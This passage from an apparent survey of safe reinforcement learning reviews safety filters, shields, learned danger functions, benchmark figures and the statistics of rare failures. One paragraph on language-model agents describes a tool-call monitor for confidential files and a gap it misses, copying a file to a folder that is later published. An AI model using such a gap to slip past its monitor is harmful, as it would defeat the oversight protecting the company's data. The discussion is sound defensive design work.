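When a safety filter overrides the agent's proposed action, the learning algorithm determines which of the two actions to store as training data. *On-policy* algorithms such as PPO assume that the current policy chose every action in the data, so Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024), in *Safety Filtering While Training*, store the proposed action. *Off-policy* algorithms such as DQN, SAC and TD3 can learn from actions the current policy didn't choose, so the paper notes that they can also treat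 the filter as an expert and store its action.

Bista recommends that the critic learn from the executed action as well as the proposed one. With PPO, training on the executed action can make corrections much more frequent. In Krasowski and colleagues' quadrotor experiments with random replacement, continuous PPO needed corrections on 86 per cent of steps after training on records of the executed action, compared with 23 per cent after training on records of the proposed one. For discrete PPO, the figures were 82 and 2 per cent. SAC needed corrections on 5 per cent of steps with either type of record.

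### The benchmark

Krasowski and colleagues compared the methods on two tasks, balancing a pendulum and holding a drone steady in a vertical plane. They used TD3, SAC, DQN and two versions of PPO, with ten random seeds for each configuration. Training lasted 60,000 steps on the pendulum and 200,000 on the drone. All the filters used the same precomputed safe set, so they differed only in how they corrected an action.

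The filtered agents learned about as fast as the unfiltered ones or faster, and earned more reward at the start. Replacement performed best on average. The table shows the drone results after training for four of the five algorithms. The first column is the violation rate without a filter, and the others are intervention rates.

| Algorithm | No filter: violations | Projection | Projection with penalty | Random replacement | Random replacement with penalty |
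|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, continuous | 94% | 47% | 44% | 23% | 10% |
| PPO, discrete | 0% | 46% | 2% | 2% | 0% |
| TD3 | 95% | 26% | 26% | 12% | 13% |
| SAC | 96% | 52% | 49% | 5% | 5% |

Projection probably needs more interventions because it leaves the system near the edge of the safe set. Krasowski and colleagues observed that few safe actions then remain at the next step, and that several unsafe proposals in a row can reduce them to almost none. Small numerical errors could also leave the projection without a solution.

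Averaged over the five algorithms, the penalty record gave the highest reward and the lowest intervention rate, for both replacement and projection. Even a constant penalty helped. The table suggests that the average hides a good deal, since the penalty made a large difference to PPO in two of four cases and almost none to TD3 or SAC. Masking was just as uneven. It gave TD3 its highest reward of any variant, and continuous PPO nearly its lowest among the filtered ones. (Its intervention rate measures the size of the safe action set, so it does not belong in the table.)

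Discrete PPO learned to keep the drone safe without a filter. A filter could help that agent only by preventing failures during training, which a comparison of final policies would not show.

Both tasks reward the agent for staying at a balance point in the middle of the safe set, so the same behaviour serves both safety and performance. The ranking may not carry over to tasks where the agent has to work near the edge of the safe set, such as driving a racing car or steering a delivery robot through a narrow street. Jin and colleagues still cited the ranking in late 2025 as a reason to prefer replacement.

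### Later comparisons

Since the journal version of the benchmark appeared in 2023, Markgraf and colleagues have examined projection more closely, on a pendulum, a drone, a heating system that balances comfort against electricity cost, and a navigation task in which the best route passes close to obstacles. They did not test replacement or masking, so their results do not change the earlier ranking.

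The same filter can be used in training in two ways. In the first, the filter is part of the environment, and the algorithm needs no changes. In the second, the filter is the last layer of the policy, and the algorithm calculates how a small change in the proposed action would change the executed action. In the steering example, small changes to a proposed angle beyond 10 degrees don't change the executed action, so the agent receives no correction. This problem is less severe in the first arrangement, because the learned value estimate usually still varies at least slightly with the proposed action.

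Markgraf and colleagues proved that both arrangements have the same optimal values under mild assumptions. The arrangements also produced the same results with A2C, an on-policy algorithm. With TD3, the second arrangement performed slightly better on the pendulum but clearly worse on the other three tasks, where some runs never converged.

The usual remedy for aliasing is a penalty that grows with the size of the correction:

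$$r' = r - w\,\|a - a^{\text{safe}}\|^2.$$

With $w = 0.001$ and angles in degrees, the penalty is 0.025 for proposing 15 degrees and 1.225 for proposing 45, so the agent again has a reason to steer less. For A2C, the penalty greatly improved results on the pendulum and the drone and slightly improved them on the heating system. It slightly lowered the return in navigation, where the best route passes near the obstacles and the penalty discourages proposals there. With suitable extra training terms, the second arrangement matched or beat the first on all four tasks for TD3, but took 3 to 12 times as long to compute.

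Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues also found that a penalty on the squared correction worked best, in experiments with a small drone in simulation and in real flight. They added a check at the start of each episode that redraws the random starting state if the filter cannot find a safe plan from it. Without this check, an episode can start in a dangerous state, from which the agent learns little. Together, the filter, the penalty and the check improved sample efficiency and removed violations during training. The final flights were also smoother, because the agent had stopped proposing actions that the filter had to correct.

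### What an agent learns behind a shield

Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues warn that an agent may come to depend on its filter, as happened when Carr and colleagues suddenly switched off their shield. In *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2022) tested whether feedback from the shield prevents this. They used a two-player version of the game *Snake*, in which a player wins by eating all its apples first or by making the other snake crash. While the snake moves along a corridor, the shield calculates the collision risk of each turn at the next crossing and blocks the turns that are too risky.

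An *uninformed* shield only blocks actions. An *informed* shield also gives the agent a reward of −100 for every blocked action, even if the agent did not propose it. The deep Q-learning agents trained for 270,000 steps, and all the shielded agents earned more reward during training than the unshielded one. Every 10,000 steps, the agents played 1,000 games without the shield to test what they had learned.

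The agents trained with an uninformed shield had not learned to avoid collisions. The table gives the final number of wins in 1,000 games for agents whose rewards encouraged them to attack the other snake. The percentages are the collision risks above which the training shield blocked a turn.

| Training | Wins without a shield | Wins with a shield |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 870 | 913 |
| Uninformed shield, 1% | 698 | 906 |
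| Informed shield, 1% | 776 | 919 |
| Informed shield, 50% | 741 | 925 |

Feedback helped, but the agent that had crashed during training still played best alone. Könighofer and colleagues suggest that the informed shield's penalties come too early. The shield penalizes a turn that might lead to a collision several moves later, but the agent never experiences the collision, so it may struggle to connect the two.

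With the shield on, the differences between the agents are small enough to be due to chance. An operator who keeps the shield therefore loses little by training the agent behind it. If the operator plans to remove the shield, the agent still has to learn what it did not learn behind it, for instance by failing in a simulator or through a gradual handover.

### A critic trained in advance or on the job

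Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding*, compared a danger function trained beforehand with one that learns alongside the agent. Their agent chooses between *options*, behaviours that last for several steps, such as driving to the next junction on the left. A set of logical rules gives the probability $p(s,a)$ that a single step is safe, using sensor readings from the neighbouring cells. A critic then learns the probability $C(s,o)$ that the whole option $o$ will be safe:

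$$C(s,o) = \mathbb{E}\Big[p(s,a)\,\big(\beta(s') + (1-\beta(s'))\,C(s',o)\big)\Big],$$

where $\beta(s')$ is the probability that the option ends in the next state. An option of three steps, each safe with probability 0.9, has a value of $0.9^3 \approx 0.73$.

The shield multiplies the agent's probability of choosing each option by the option's safety value, $C(s,o)$, and rescales the results to add up to 1. If the agent would otherwise be equally likely to choose either of two options, with safety values of 0.9 and 0.1, the shield makes it pick the safer one nine times out of ten. The agent can still choose dangerous options, but it rarely does.

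The critic's target depends only on how each option behaves, not on which options the agent chooses. Data from any policy can therefore train it, and its estimates remain valid as the agent improves, unlike those of most safety critics. However, the estimates cover only what happens before the option ends, so an option that safely reaches a junction with no safe way out still gets a high value.

The experiments simulated a car in a city, with 500,000 steps per run and ten runs per method. On the larger map, the car had to avoid a military zone and, during school hours, take a long detour around pedestrians. With a pre-trained critic, it had almost no violations. With a critic that learned during the task, it had 87 per cent fewer violations than an agent that used the same options without any safety mechanism, and 83 per cent fewer than a Lagrangian agent. Those two agents were the only baselines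 that consistently solved the task.

Many violations can remain even after these percentage reductions. In Ascari and colleagues' tuning runs, the chosen Lagrangian setting averaged 773 violations on this map. If the main runs were similar, a cut of 83 per cent would leave about 130. Agents that simply received a penalty for violations had about 140 in tuning but never reached the goal.

On a smaller map, the car sometimes repeated its previous action instead of taking the one it had chosen. The pre-trained critic cut violations by 99 per cent compared with the Lagrangian agent and by 98 per cent compared with a shield that checked only single steps. The critic learned online cut them by 80 and 75 per cent, respectively.

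Pre-training looks far better in these figures, but Ascari and colleagues do not report how many steps or violations it took. It might have caused few violations, because the rules can identify an unsafe step before the car takes it. A critic trained on the usual failure signal learns that a step was unsafe only after the failure. The experiments also assume correct rules and noise-free sensors, so the online critic had better information than most agents would.

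### How much evidence rare failures demand

Suppose a finished robot makes $n$ independent trips without a failure. If its true failure probability is $p$, the chance of such a clean record is $(1-p)^n$. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of $p$ at which this chance falls to 0.05:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

The 3 comes from $\ln 20 \approx 2.996$. To show that its failure probability is below 1 in 10, the delivery robot needs 29 trips without a failure. To show that it is below 1 in 10,000, the robot needs about 30,000 such trips, which take 104 days of continuous driving at five minutes per trip. A single failure raises that requirement to about 47,000 trips.

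A robot that is safe enough can also fail the test. If its true failure probability is 1 in 20,000 per trip, half the permitted figure, it has only a 22 per cent chance of completing 30,000 trips without a failure. Even at 1 in 100,000, it has a 26 per cent chance of failing at least once in those trips.

By this standard, most experiments in the field are small. Könighofer and colleagues' shielded snakes had no collisions in 1,000 games each, which by itself shows only that each agent's risk is below about 0.3 per cent per game. A shield's designer can also use a model and a calculation to prove safety, and use the trials to check the assumptions. If a learned danger function has no such proof, most of the evidence for its safety has to come from trials.

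The 3/n rule also requires independent trials of an unchanged system. Thirty thousand consecutive steps in one corridor don't count as 30,000 independent trials. Retraining the agent or its critic restarts the count, because the new agent may visit different states.

Training data is also hard to collect when failures are rare. If a robot fails once in 10,000 trips, collecting 100 examples of failure takes about a million trips. Designers can stage or simulate failures instead, but then they choose which kinds of failure the danger function is trained on.

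## Scalability and the need for a model

A designer needs a model of the machine to simulate failures. Shields and reachability filters need one from the start. Larger problems require more computation before the agent starts, more computation for each decision, and more human work to write the model and the safety rules, and these three requirements grow at different rates.

### The size of a grid

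Exact reachability stores a value for every cell of a grid. With 100 points per state variable, $n$ variables need $100^n$ cells. The table assumes 8 bytes per cell and a computer that updates a billion cells per second. One round applies the Bellman equation once to every cell.

| State variables | Example | Cells | Storage | Time per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Car approaching a wall | $10^4$ | 80 kilobytes | 10 microseconds |
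| 4 | Pole on a moving cart | $10^8$ | 0.8 gigabytes | 0.1 seconds |
| 6 | Drone in a vertical plane | $10^{12}$ | 8 terabytes | 17 minutes |
| 10 | Drone in three dimensions | $10^{20}$ | 800 million terabytes | 3,200 years |

A coarser grid has fewer cells but is less precise. Ten points per variable would reduce the last row to $10^{10}$ cells. But ten points between 0 and 30 m/s are 3.3 m/s apart, and a car with weak brakes needs 12.5 metres to stop from 10 m/s and 22.2 metres from 13.3 m/s. A filter that rounds the speed up to stay safe could reserve almost 10 metres more road than the car needs.

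Looking up a finished value takes almost no time, however large the grid was. The obstacle is the computation beforehand.

### Counting the states of a shield

The time to compute a shield grows linearly with the number of states, but the number of states grows exponentially with the number of features. The water tank's shield had 602 states. Adding a heater with 10 settings, an outdoor temperature with 20 levels and the hour of the day would give the model $602 \times 10 \times 20 \times 24$, or about 2.9 million, states, and the computation would take 4,800 times as long.

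The safety rules use none of the three features, although all of them matter for saving energy. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) therefore recommends computing the shield from a reduced model that keeps only the features relevant to safety. The agent still observes everything, and a translation function maps each observation to a state of the reduced model.

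A designer can sometimes leave a feature out of the model even though it affects safety. For example, the water level depends on the hour if people draw more water in the morning. A model without the hour is still valid if it treats the largest outflow as possible at all times, but the resulting shield is more cautious than necessary at night.

Claims about "billions of states" also depend on what is being counted. Nine features with ten values each make a billion combinations. The 2020 method for partially observable problems handled billions of belief supports, which are sets of states, and 30 states have more than a billion subsets.

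### Writing the model

Pranger and Könighofer argue that shields are not widely used in reinforcement learning because of the engineering effort they require. Their earlier tool, Tempest, computes shields for probabilistic environments, but it ran from the command line, and users had to write their own code to connect its output to a learning algorithm. They also had to describe the environment in PRISM, a modelling language that few reinforcement learning researchers know.

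The new Python library TempestPy removes most of the first obstacle. The user supplies a PRISM model, a property such as the smallest probability of reaching an unsafe state within 15 steps, and a threshold such as 0.05. The library computes the risk of every action once, before training. It then wraps the environment in a pre-shield or a post-shield that works with standard learning software.

MiniGridSafe, a companion collection of small grid worlds, addresses the modelling problem for its own environments. Users can add slippery tiles, controls that sometimes repeat the last action, and opponents that patrol or follow the agent. The software then generates the PRISM model, so the model matches the environment and the user needs no translation function.

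In one demonstration, an agent had to cross slippery ground beside lava. With thresholds of 0.01 and 0.001, shielded agents earned high rewards early and had few accidents, while unshielded agents kept slipping into the lava throughout training. In another demonstration, where an opponent tried to catch the agent, the unshielded agent never learned to avoid the opponent, but an agent with a worst-case shield soon reached the goal reliably.

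Outside these grids, somebody still has to write the model and the translation function. Tempest also stores every state explicitly, which limits it to small state spaces. Pranger and Könighofer plan to use symbolic model checking, which represents large sets of states by compact formulas.

### A safe set without a grid

PS2-RL, the method in *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (Yun, Li and Azizan, 2026), avoids the grid by never computing the whole safe set. Like recovery-based shielding, it checks by simulation that a backup policy can safely return the system to a *base set* within a fixed time. The designer has to certify only the base set, a small region around an equilibrium where a linear controller can hold the system.

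A better backup policy can recover from more states, which gives the agent more freedom. Yun and colleagues therefore train this policy by reinforcement learning. A state is worth $\beta^N$ if the policy safely reaches the base set in $N$ steps, and 0 if it fails. With $\beta = 0.99$, reaching it in 10 steps is worth 0.90 and reaching it in 100 steps is worth 0.37, so the policy learns to return quickly as well as safely.

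The learned policy does not need its own certificate because the safety check holds even if the policy is poor. With a poor policy, fewer simulated recoveries succeed, so the agent has less freedom to act.

The task policy trains with a final layer that changes each proposed action as little as possible while preserving the recovery. The layer solves a quadratic program with

$$M = (N+1)\,n_S + n_B + 2m$$

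constraints, where $N+1$ is the number of points on the simulated recovery path, $n_S$ the number of safety rules, $n_B$ the number of conditions for the base set, and $m$ the number of action variables. For a drone with four action variables and one safety rule, this gives $101 + 1 + 8 = 110$. With three rules it gives 312, and the time per decision rose only from 0.62 to 0.82 milliseconds.

The number of state variables $n$ affects a different part of the work, calculating how a small change now would shift the recovery path. This takes time proportional to at most $n^3$. Going from 10 to 20 variables multiplies this limit by eight, while a grid would grow from $10^{20}$ to $10^{40}$ cells.

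The largest system in the experiments was a simulated drone with 10 state variables. It had to track a vertical loop that peaked at 3.5 metres while staying below a ceiling at 3 metres. The table gives the typical position error and the share of safe episodes over 10 training runs with 1,000 test episodes each.

| Method | Position error | Safe episodes |
|---|---|---|
| PS2-RL, learned backup policy | 0.59 m | 100% |
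| PS2-RL, hand-designed backup policy | 1.34 m | 100% |
| Model predictive shielding | 1.99 m | 100% |
| Control barrier function | 3.71 m | 100% |
| CPO | 10.62 m | 70.0% |

The learned backup policy could recover from 84 per cent of the states relevant to the task, compared with 60 per cent for the hand-designed one. The difference was largest near the ceiling, where the learned policy could recover from 69 per cent of states and the hand-designed one from 36 per cent. On a simpler vehicle with three state variables, Yun and colleagues could compare their safe set with one computed on a grid. With a longer recovery time, their set covered 98 per cent of the largest possible safe set at the one speed they checked.

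As with other shields, the agent came to rely on the final layer. When it was removed after training, no episode was safe. Adding the layer only after training also gave 100 per cent safety, but made tracking errors 41 to 45 per cent larger.

PS2-RL's guarantee assumes deterministic dynamics that the designer knows exactly, a starting state inside the safe set, and a fast enough controller. The method therefore reduces the need for computing power much more than the need for a model. All the tests were in simulation.

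### Shields that learn their model

Other methods learn what a shield needs to predict, so the designer can start with less knowledge. The table lists five of them.

| Method | Supplied by the designer | Learned from experience | Remaining guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive probabilistic shielding | All states and possible transitions | Transition probabilities | Statistical error bounds, with one of three estimators |
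| Dynamic shielding | Simplified observations and a safety rule | A finite automaton | Safety in the limit, for deterministic systems |
| Latent shielding | A label for every violation | A world model and a violation detector | None for the real environment |
| ProSh | A cost signal and a budget | The lowest achievable future cost | A limit on expected cost that depends on the critic's error |
| ADVICE | Labels for how episodes end | A classifier for actions | A bound on misclassification, under assumptions |

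**Adaptive probabilistic shielding** counts how often each action leads to each next state. From these counts it estimates an interval for every transition probability, and by default the shield assumes the least favourable values in the intervals. The estimator with a guarantee uses Hoeffding's inequality, by which $n$ trials of an action give an interval of

$$\pm\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta_T)}{2n}}$$

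around the observed frequency, where $\delta_T$ is the tolerated chance of error for one transition. If the designer accepts a total error probability of 0.1 and the model has 1,000 uncertain transitions, $\delta_T$ is 0.0001. Estimating one probability to within 0.05 then takes about 2,000 trials of the same action in the same state.

The main experiments in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* used an estimator that needs less data but has no such guarantee. On 5 per cent of steps, the agent ignored the shield and chose at random from all actions, because an overly restrictive shield could otherwise have prevented it from collecting the data needed to relax the shield.

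The five test environments had between 202 and 2,000 states. In one, the agent had to visit checkpoints near a gravity well. The final policy failed in 99 per cent of episodes without a shield and in about 4 per cent with the adaptive shield, but the average reward fell from 30.4 to 8.3. A shield with the true probabilities had a similar failure rate and an average reward of 19.9, so having to learn the probabilities reduced the reward by more than half.

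In another environment, the agent chose between a safe road and a more rewarding but risky one, each 100 steps long. A shield that looked ahead 100 steps kept the agent on the safe road. When it looked ahead 75 steps or fewer, the agent took the risky road and failed in 40 per cent of episodes. Shortening the horizon to save computation can therefore remove the protection altogether.

Dynamic shielding starts without a list of states. Waga, Castellano and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments*, arrange the agent's past actions and observations in a tree and merge branches that have behaved alike. This produces a finite automaton, which the program uses to compute an ordinary shield. Because of the merging, after a crash in one place the shield can also protect the agent in similar places. But with little data, the algorithm can merge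 situations that only look alike, and the shield then blocks safe actions. Waga and colleagues therefore merge two branches only if they agree over a long enough sequence, and treat untried actions as safe.

In a car-racing game, this reduced the number of training episodes in which the car spun off the road by about 77 per cent, from 180 to roughly 41. In a grid with a second robot that moved at random, undesired episodes fell by only 20 per cent, and the final controller was slightly less safe than one trained without a shield. Learning the automaton also lengthened each training run by up to two and a half hours. The proof of safety in the limit requires that the agent eventually tries every action the shield allows, so it offers little assurance about early training.

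**Latent shielding** works directly from images. In *Do Androids Dream of Electric Fences?*, He, León and Belardinelli (2021) trained a world model together with a network that detects violations in its latent states. Before each action in a visual grid world, the shield simulated 20 possible futures, each two steps long. If too many of them contained a violation, it tried other actions. The shield was off at first, because an untrained detector might have labelled everything unsafe and stopped the agent from exploring.

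| Violations in the visual grid world | No shield | Latent shield |
|---|---|---|
| Per test episode, fixed layout | 2.25 | 0.30 |
| Per test episode, changing layouts | 33.7 | 4.5 |
| During training, fixed layout | 2,306 | 1,262 |
| During training, changing layouts | 15,309 | 14,018 |

The sevenfold reduction applies only after training. With changing layouts, the shield prevented only 8 per cent of violations during training. A shield that could run the simulator's own program had no violations during or after training. He et al. accept that the agent has to visit unsafe states to learn which states are unsafe, unless it can train elsewhere first.

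**ProSh** replaces the model with a critic. Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli (2025), in *PROSH*, build on the risk budgets of probabilistic shielding. Their critic estimates the lowest future cost that any policy could achieve after an action. If the agent's chosen mixture of actions would exceed its budget on average, the shield adds the safest known action to the mixture until the expected cost fits. If the critic is wrong by at most $\Delta$ for every state and action, the expected cost with budget $d$ is at most

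$$d + \frac{2\Delta}{1-\gamma}.$$

With $\gamma = 0.99$ and an error of 0.05, the second term is 10, as large as the whole budget in four of the six test tasks. Measuring $\Delta$ would also require the true minimum cost everywhere, which the agent does not know.

ProSh performed better than this bound suggests. Its average cost stayed within the limit throughout training on two simulated running tasks, and after a short initial period on two tasks that involved driving in circles. On two harder navigation tasks, the average stayed below the limit, but the spread across the three training runs extended above it. The one baseline that was safe on those tasks earned almost no reward.

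**ADVICE** (Bethell, Gerasimou and colleagues, 2024, *Safe Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments via Adaptive Shielding*) is closest to an ordinary danger function. The agent first acts without protection for 1,000 episodes. A network then learns a compact representation that places safe state-action pairs far from unsafe ones. For each new action, the shield checks the five nearest examples and by default requires four to be safe. If violations become more frequent, it requires all five.

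In simulated driving tasks, ADVICE had about half as many violations as other methods for safe exploration, but the main plots leave out the earlier, unprotected episodes. If an agent failed at a constant rate, halving that rate for the last 1,000 of 2,000 episodes would reduce total failures by only a quarter. Bethell and colleagues report that ADVICE still ended with fewer violations than a Lagrangian method that applied its constraint from the beginning.

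The theoretical guarantee covers only the classifier. If safe and unsafe codes are separated by a margin $m$ and the noise in the code is normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$, the probability of misclassifying an action is at most $e^{-m^2/(2\sigma^2)}$. A margin of three standard deviations gives a bound of about 1 per cent. But the training labels mark an action as unsafe only if it causes immediate failure, so an action correctly classified as safe can still lead the agent into a dangerous state.

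ADVICE also scales poorly with the number of action variables. To replace an unsafe action, it divides each variable into levels and checks every combination. With ten levels per variable, a car with two controls has 100 combinations, while a robot with 12 joints has $10^{12}$.

### What scales with a learned danger function and what does not

Most learned danger functions avoid this search. A critic evaluates an action with one pass through a neural network, and the time needed depends on the size of the network rather than the number of possible states. The input can be a camera image, as in latent safety filters. Contact between objects is also less of an obstacle. The SQRL critic learned to recognize when a robot hand was about to drop a cube, without equations for the forces between the fingers and the cube.

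Labels are harder to scale than written rules. In a simulator, a program can label each failure automatically, but people have to label real recordings, such as those of the spilled Skittles, by hand. A rule such as "stay below 3 metres" applies to every flight without further work.

A larger network does not make the training data cover more situations. Suppose a delivery robot's risk depends on weather, light, floor, load and traffic, each with four possible values, giving 1,024 combinations. If all are equally common and the robot fails once in 10,000 trips, it needs about 10 million trips to average one failure per combination. A network may generalise from far fewer trips, but the designer does not know in advance which combinations it will generalise to.

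Certification becomes even harder when the inputs are images. A computer can check each of the water tank's 602 states, but the number of possible 64-by-64-pixel colour images has nearly 30,000 digits, so nobody can check a danger function on every one. PS2-RL avoids this difficulty for its learned backup policy by checking only the recovery from the current state. That check requires a model that can predict the recovery.

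### Agents built on language models

A designer cannot write down a finite state model for a language model that sends emails, edits files and uses websites, because the state includes the conversation so far and the contents of the mailboxes and websites. Part of the shield construction still works, because the safety rule can be finite. "After opening a confidential file, send nothing outside the company" needs an automaton with three states: no confidential file opened yet, file opened, and rule broken. A program outside the language model can update this automaton at each tool call and block any call that would break the rule. Without a model of the environment, it cannot work backwards to find the dangerous states. If the agent copies the file to a folder that another program later publishes, the check allows it because copying is permitted. A learned safety value can in principle recognise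 such situations from examples. *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding* uses such a value to filter text, but its threshold limits only false alarms, not the number of unsafe answers that get through.

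## Errors in models and in danger functions

The check on an agent's tool calls misses the published folder because its designer did not anticipate that route. Every shield has this weakness, because its proof holds only under certain conditions. Let $M^*$ be the real environment, $\mathcal M$ the set of environments that the model allows, $H$ the states that cause real harm, and $F$ the failure states in the specification. For every policy $\pi$ that a worst-case shield permits,

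$$M^* \in \mathcal M \ \text{ and } \ H \subseteq F \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \Pr\nolimits_{\pi,M^*}(s_t \in H \text{ for some } t) = 0.$$

If either condition is false, the agent may still be safe, but the proof no longer gives any reason to think so.

### One missing feature

*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) tests shields on a version of Pac-Man in which the player collects coins and avoids one ghost. The map has 28 free cells, so there are up to $2^{28}$, or about 268 million, coin layouts for each position of the player and the ghost. The shield's model needs only 4,624 states because it leaves out the coins, which don't affect how anything moves.

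Suppose a programmer now makes the ghost move two cells per step once fewer than five coins remain. A worst-case shield built on the old model lets the player stop two cells from the ghost, because in that model the ghost moves only one cell per step. Late in the game, the ghost catches the player. The proof is still correct for the old model, and tests that end before the ghost speeds up would show no violations.

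The specification can also leave out a danger. A rule that only forbids hitting a wall allows a car to brake so hard that it injures a passenger.

### Shields for a whole range of models

One fix is to enlarge the set $\mathcal M$. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues estimate an interval for each transition probability and assume the worst values, as adaptive probabilistic shielding does, but they combine the intervals with a risk budget.

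In the delivery robot example, two failures in 25 trips on the short route give an estimated risk of 0.08, with a 95 per cent interval from about 0.01 to 0.26. With a budget of 0.1, a shield that uses the estimate allows the short route on every trip. A robust shield uses the upper end of the interval and allows it on at most $0.1/0.26$, or 38 per cent, of trips. At the true risk of 0.2, the robot with the robust shield fails on 7.7 per cent of trips and earns 7.5 on average. It could earn 8 if the shield used the true risk.

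A model has many transition probabilities, and the confidence intervals for all of them have to be right at once. One of the test environments, a grid with 225 states and five actions, has up to $225^2 \times 5$, or about 253,000, possible transitions. For an overall confidence of 95 per cent, each interval can have only about a 2 in 10 million chance of being wrong. If 1,000 samples of an action never led to a particular state, the probability of that transition could still be as high as 1.6 per cent. After 20,000 samples the upper limit is 0.08 per cent, but no number of samples brings it to zero. The designer therefore has to know which transitions are possible, or assume that every possible transition has at least some minimum probability.

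The experiments covered two versions each of Pac-Man, the grid and a media-streaming task, with between 10 and 20,000 samples per state and action. Shields based on single estimates earned good rewards but often missed the required safety level when samples were few. The robust shields met it in every case, with lower rewards that approached those of a fully known model as the samples increased. In a slippery version of Pac-Man, small samples left too much uncertainty for any shield to meet the requirement. The safety tests were short. Fifteen episodes without a failure show only that the risk is below about 18 per cent, while the limit in ordinary Pac-Man was 5 per cent, so most of the assurance comes from the proof.

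The samples also came from a simulator. If the simulated floor is always dry, more samples only narrow the intervals around the wrong value.

### Shields that adapt to friction

Another repair is to estimate the missing feature while the agent is running. Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts*, let gravity, friction, mass, damping and inertia vary between episodes without telling the agent. Their model predicts the next state as

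$$\hat s_{t+1} = \sum_{i=1}^{k} b_i\, g_i(s_t,a_t).$$

The functions $g_i$ are neural networks trained in advance on a million steps under varied conditions. During an episode, the program only has to fit the coefficients $b_i$ to recent movements, which is quick.

The shield samples several actions and predicts where each one leads. It also tracks recent prediction errors and computes a margin $\Gamma_t$ that should cover 98 per cent of them. An action passes if its predicted clearance is more than $2\Gamma_t$, since the predicted positions of both the robot and the obstacle may be off. A predicted clearance of 30 centimetres is enough when the margin is 10 centimetres, but not when it is 20. If no action passes, the shield takes the one with the most predicted clearance.

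If each prediction stays within its margin with probability $1-\delta$, the long-run share of unsafe steps is at most $\delta + \bar\epsilon(1-\delta)$, where $\bar\epsilon$ is the share of steps at which no action passes. With $\delta = 0.02$ and $\bar\epsilon = 0$, the bound allows 20 unsafe steps in an episode of 1,000. With $\bar\epsilon = 0.1$, it allows 118.

Kwon and colleagues trained simulated robots with parameter values between 0.3 and 1.7, then tested them with extra obstacles and with values from 0.15 to 0.3 and from 1.7 to 2.5. The full method, which also penalises risky actions during training, generally had few violations and good returns. The six baselines did worse overall, even though they received the true parameter values. Episodes took 5 to 45 per cent longer to run than with the unshielded base algorithm.

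For the first 100 steps of each episode, the shield operates without its error margin while it collects data, so the agent has the least protection just after conditions change. The shield also usually looks only one or two steps ahead, which is not far enough to stop a fast car on ice. Kwon and colleagues warn of false confidence if the data collected in advance cover extreme conditions poorly.

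### How danger functions come to underestimate risk

A learned danger function has no formal safety guarantee that errors could invalidate. *FAITH* (2026), a filter for complex robots, describes its learned safety critic as a practical estimate rather than a formal certificate. Such estimates can fail when the training data lack the relevant actions. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025) points out that a critic trained on a cautious fallback policy may learn only from actions that never touch a bag, but is then used to evaluate a task policy that drags the bag across a table.

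A danger function with good average accuracy can still lead to unsafe behaviour, because failures are rare and lie at the extremes. *Certified Safety Curation* (2026) trained safety scores on nine tasks and used them to select which recorded behaviour to imitate. The scores ranked whole episodes with 80 to 100 per cent accuracy on new data. But across training runs with different random seeds, the top 1 per cent of the rankings overlapped by as little as 39 per cent on some tasks. On a swimming task, the score was 99.6 per cent accurate and very consistent, yet the resulting policy had a cost of 58.9 against a budget of 20.

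An agent that searches for good actions makes these errors worse. Suppose a robot can choose among 1,000 actions: 900 that earn 1 point and fail with probability 0.02, and 100 shortcuts that earn 2 points and fail with probability 0.2. The danger function is right on average, with independent, normally distributed errors that have a standard deviation of 0.05. A filter blocks every action with an estimated risk above 0.1.

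The filter catches 97.7 per cent of the shortcuts, so on average 2.3 of the 100 get through. The probability that at least one gets through is $1 - 0.977^{100} \approx 0.90$. Whether the robot then takes one depends on how it chooses among the allowed actions.

| Choice | Chance of taking a shortcut | Failure probability |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.3% | 0.02 |
| Highest reward | 90% | 0.18 |

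The robot that maximises reward fails almost as often with the filter as without it. This result assumes that the filter's errors are independent, which is the worst case. A neural network tends to make similar errors on similar actions, so 100 similar shortcuts give the robot fewer chances to find a mistake in the filter than 100 independent ones would.

Choosing the action with the lowest estimated risk causes a related error. If all 100 actions have a true risk of 0.2, the lowest estimate will be about 0.075 on average. In general, for estimates with random errors $\epsilon_a$ that average zero,

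$$\mathbb{E}\big[\min_a\,(Q_C(s,a) + \epsilon_a)\big] \le \min_a Q_C(s,a).$$

Gao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration*, compared the costs estimated by CPO and the PID Lagrangian method with the average cost of 1,000 episodes under the same policy. Both methods consistently underestimated costs during training, and the Bellman equation then passes the low estimates on to earlier states. Their method stores unsafe states and adds an extra cost to any state that resembles them, which greatly reduced violations at similar rewards. *Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses several critics and replaces their cost estimate with an upper confidence bound, so that the agent avoids actions for which the critics' estimates differ.

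### Calibrating an alarm on 25 failures

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that can set an alarm threshold with a guaranteed miss rate, however poor the underlying danger function is. *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (Feldman, Vincent and colleagues, 2025) applies it to small drones. A person watches simulated flights and stops each one when it becomes unsafe. The program stores the $N$ states in which flights were stopped and uses them to calibrate the alarm.

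1. For each stored state, measure the distance to its nearest neighbour among the others.
2. Sort these distances and take the one at position $k = \lceil (N+1)(1-\epsilon) \rceil$ as the radius $r$, where $\epsilon$ is the tolerated miss rate.
3. In flight, raise the alarm whenever the drone comes within $r$ of a stored state.

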